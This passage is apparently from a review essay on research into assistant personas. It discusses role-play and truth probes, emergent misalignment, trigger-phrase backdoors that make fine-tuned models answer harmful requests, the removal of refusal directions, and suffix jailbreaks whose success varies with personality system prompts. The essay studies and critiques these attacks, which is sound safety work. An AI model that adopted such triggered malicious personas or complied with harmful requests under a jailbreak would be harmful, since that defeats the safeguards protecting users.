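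The axis may also depend on language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built assistant directions in many languages and compared them with the English one. The average cosine similarity was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little. The difference between the assistant and other characters was also about half as large in the second group. A floor calibrated in English might therefore work poorly against a jailbreak in a language with little training text.

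### Playing a character and representing its beliefs as true

A model that speaks as another character may or may not have changed what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with historical characters, whose false beliefs are easy to identify. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether" but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so their truth value cannot explain any difference in how a model represents them.

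They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B, with repeats on Qwen 3 8B. They induced 15 characters using system prompts, biographical examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 300 in-character replies, and a longer procedure called Open Character Training. For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow area, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.

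A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements then scored each claim, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The researchers also put a false claim in the model's mouth, replied that many experts disagree, and checked whether the model stood by it. A third test asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for the three kinds of training in Llama:

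| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on a character's replies | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompts and biographical examples also changed what the model said far more than what it represented as true. Sturgeon and colleagues give an example in their online summary, in which they challenged a model fine-tuned to speak as Darwin about the aether. It stayed in character and backed down, replying "I confess I am no physicist". But the fine-tuned models stood by 64.9% of the true claims that their characters would have accepted.

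The contrast with emergent misalignment is probably real but somewhat exaggerated. The shift of 0.28 comes from the two groups of statements that moved most, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, whereas the shifts for the characters are averages over everything the character would have believed. Neutral statements hardly moved. In a fairer check, character training used the same recipe and amount of data as the misaligned models, and emergent misalignment still produced the larger shift.

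By another measure, though, Open Character Training changed the model more than emergent misalignment did. When the researchers retrained the probe after each kind of training, the new truth direction had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the old one after Open Character Training and 0.58 after emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds.

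A jailbreak that assigns a character through the prompt resembles the lightest of these methods. If the result also holds for such jailbreaks, they can produce a harmful reply without changing the model's underlying beliefs about the world. Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-trained models similarly answered requests that they still rated as harmful. But the experiment tested beliefs about physics and history, and its result might not extend to a character's attitude to harm.

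### A character shared by fine-tuning and jailbreaks

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that emergent misalignment and persona jailbreaks activate the same internal representations, which training can leave dormant until a prompt triggers them.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on ordinary questions about health, careers and cars, with replies from an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant. They then sent 100 harmful instructions in prompts written to suit the trained character. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of these prompts from at most 1% to 45–81%. In another version, the models learned the bad character only for questions that began with a trigger phrase. These models refused at least 92% of harmful requests without the trigger, but gave harmful answers to 44–95% when the trigger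 was combined with a prompt suited to the character.

Su and colleagues measured the models' internal activity along a direction associated with evil replies. In the Qwen model with the evil character, successful jailbreaks produced activity far along this direction, while direct requests that the model refused stayed near the baseline. They describe this evidence as correlational, but it is weaker than that suggests, because they averaged the activity over the tokens of the reply. One set of recordings therefore comes from a model writing malicious text and the other from a model writing refusals. The direction would probably separate these two kinds of text even if it had no influence on which one the model wrote. Comparing successful and failed jailbreaks at the last token of the prompt would be more informative, as would removing the direction and repeating the attack.

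A general weakening of refusals could also explain the behavioural results. Training on made-up facts raised jailbreak success to 72% in Llama and 81% in Qwen, about as much as training on malice did (76% and 81%), which a shared representation of evil wouldn't obviously predict. The hallucinating models may also have invented some of their instructions, which the judge could have counted as usable. Fine-tuning on the same questions with good advice would show how much of the increase depends on character.

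The same prompts almost never worked on the original models, which suggests that the successful attacks reveal a tendency that fine-tuning created. The models with a trigger are different, because they have a standing tendency that ordinary tests would miss. The experimenters know it exists because they put it there.

### Claims about minds without the refusal direction

Removing refusals can change answers that have nothing to do with harmful requests. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, then asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 the extent to which various things have minds. The average rating rose by 2.3 points for chatbots, 2.1 for technology such as cars and robots, 2.3 for things like mountains and the ocean, and 1.6 for animals.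 The models' average rating of their own consciousness, agency and similar traits rose by 2.1 points.

Scores on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, did not change significantly. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses claims about minds without harming social reasoning. But the tests could have missed a modest effect. Accuracy on one fell by 4.2 percentage points (p = 0.063), and another had only 70 questions.

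Some of the evidence fits the view that the higher ratings are the models' real opinion, which safety training had masked. Of the 260 harmful requests used to find the refusal direction, 253 had nothing to do with AI systems having human qualities, so the method didn't produce the effect itself. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the direction for attributing minds was nearly perpendicular to the one for refusing, while in the chat version the two pointed partly in opposite directions. In a control, ratings of the same subjects' physical properties, such as a robot's durability, didn't shift significantly.

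That comparison shows that post-training linked the two directions, but not how the models would answer without the link. The researchers gave the questionnaire only to the chat models, before and after the edit. If the edit reveals answers that predate post-training, the base models should give similar ratings, but nobody has checked this.

The size of the effect also depended heavily on whether the models reasoned before answering. The table gives the change in rating after the edit for two of the questions:

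| Question and model | Reasoning first | Answering directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own consciousness, Gemma-2-2B | +3.6 | +6.7 |
| Own consciousness, Gemma-2-9B | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Own consciousness, Llama-3-8B | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Belief in God, Gemma-2-2B | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Belief in God, Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Belief in God, Llama-3-8B | +2.8 | +1.0 |

Gemma-2-2B moves more than halfway up the scale towards belief in God in one format and not at all in the other. If the attack had revealed a hidden opinion that was there all along, the answers should vary less between formats.

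The edit may instead make the models more inclined to agree. Adding the refusal direction in earlier experiments seemed to favour negative answers, so removing it could raise ratings on almost any question. Ratings of human minds rose by only 0.7 points, which seems to count against this, but those ratings presumably started near the top of the scale. The researchers could test this explanation by also using the control with physical properties as a questionnaire. If the edited models also gave higher ratings for a robot's durability, much of the effect would have little to do with minds. The present evidence is consistent with either a mask or a mimic.

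The comparison with people slightly favours the view that the edit produced the models' answers rather than recovered them. Before the edit, the models attributed less mind to chatbots, technology, nature and animals than 500 US adults did. Afterwards, they attributed more than the adults did to all of these except animals. A model that had only recovered the views in its training text might be expected to end up nearer the human average, although people's writing can differ from their survey answers.

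### The same attack on a model in different states

The experiments so far change a model and look for side effects. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied only the system prompt for each model and attack. They used five personality descriptions, one for each "Big Five" trait, and none of the descriptions mentions safety. They tested seven open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with three attacks and 50 harmful requests. The temperature was zero, so random sampling can't explain the differences in results.

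The table gives attack success rates for LAA, an attack that searches for an effective suffix using the model's token probabilities:

| System prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No personality | 2% | 14% | 88% | 90% |
| Openness | 14% | 38% | 84% | 82% |
| Conscientiousness | 58% | 14% | 76% | 86% |
| Extraversion | 16% | 18% | 80% | 38% |
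| Agreeableness | 10% | 6% | 72% | 52% |
| Neuroticism | 44% | 22% | 72% | 72% |

Without a personality prompt, the last two models look equally vulnerable, but Llama-3.1-8B resists most of the attacks when prompted to be extraverted. Prompting it to be agreeable cut the success rate of a different attack, AutoDAN, from 54% to 2%. Harmful requests made without an attack never succeeded, with or without a personality prompt, so the prompts did not simply switch refusals off.

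No trait is consistently safe or unsafe. For example, conscientiousness added 56 percentage points to LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B but nothing to AutoDAN's. To check whether the prompts' meaning matters, Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each description and tested them on Llama-2-13B. The traits kept the same order by average success rate, and differences between traits explained about 74% of the variation. But wording mattered too. The original description of agreeableness lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases raised it to 18% on average.

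"Personality" may also be the wrong name for what changed in Llama-2-7B. The researchers tried 15 ordinary role prompts that users had shared online, such as "Data Analyst" and "Resume Editor", and all of them raised LAA's success rate on this model, to between 10% and 86%. Almost any system prompt might do the same. A neutral prompt of the same length, such as a description of the weather, would be the obvious control.

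The most striking figure also depends on other conditions. At a temperature of 1, LAA succeeded on 20% of requests to Llama-2-7B with no personality prompt, rather than 2%. On two other sets of harmful requests, with a phrase-matching judge, it never succeeded on this model in any state. But the effect held on a larger set of 520 requests from the same source as the original 50, where conscientiousness raised success from 1.5% to 54%.

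A probe on Llama-2-13B's internal state before the reply predicted which attacks would succeed, and the average reading for each state correlated closely with its success rate (r = 0.94). The probe's direction could reflect the answer the model is about to give, as probes at the end of the prompt often do, and Park and colleagues don't claim that it causes the difference in success rates.

These results make it hard to treat an attack success rate as a fixed property of a model's weights. Park and colleagues write it as ASR(m, a, s), for a model m, an attack a and a state s, and judging by their data, it also seems to depend on the set of requests and the temperature. On the proportional account of dispositions, a claim that a model is robust would need results from a range of states. There is no agreed list of states to include, and Park and colleagues don't offer their five personalities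 as one.

### Pushing a model and letting go

None of these experiments tests whether a tendency returns after a disturbance. Zare proposes an experiment that would. The experimenter applies a disturbance for some time, removes it, and measures how far the earlier behaviour returns in a range of comparable situations. These situations must not repeat the prompt or reward that originally produced the behaviour. A single brief disturbance would show nothing, because any system drifts back once the disturbance ends.

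The experiment also needs a second system that behaves the same way before the perturbation but acquired that behaviour differently. For refusals, one system could be a model with ordinary safety training. The other could be a model that refuses only because its system prompt tells it to, or one trained to refuse when it detects signs of an evaluation. If both systems recover equally well, the test has failed to distinguish a stable disposition from an imitation of one. The model trained to respond to signs of an evaluation is a harder comparison than the prompted model, which is probably too easy because it would stop refusing as soon as the experimenter removed its instructions.

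The conversation with the information broker looks like a partial version of this test, because Qwen's state returned to the assistant's range and some refusals came back. But the perturbation was never removed, since the jailbreak was still in the conversation. The ordinary questions may also have pushed the model back towards the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message strongly predicted a model's position on the axis, so requests for explanations probably act as cues for the assistant. A version that met Zare's conditions would use follow-up questions that don't favour either character.

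Another difficulty is that a chat model may fail to recover only because of the text in its context. Suppose an experimenter pushes a model's activations away from refusal for ten turns and then stops. The weights haven't changed, so if the software recomputes the internal states from the transcript, the model will behave exactly as an unperturbed model would if given the same transcript, harmful replies included. Zare accepts that "returning to a stable state" is a largely figurative description for models without lasting memory.

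The test would be more informative if the perturbation changed the weights. An experimenter could fine-tune both systems until they stop refusing, continue training them on unrelated harmless text, and compare how quickly refusals return. Even a fast recovery would only show that the tendency to refuse is stable. As Zare points out, a harmful disposition can recover as well as a good one, so someone still has to judge whether the behaviour the model returns to is good.
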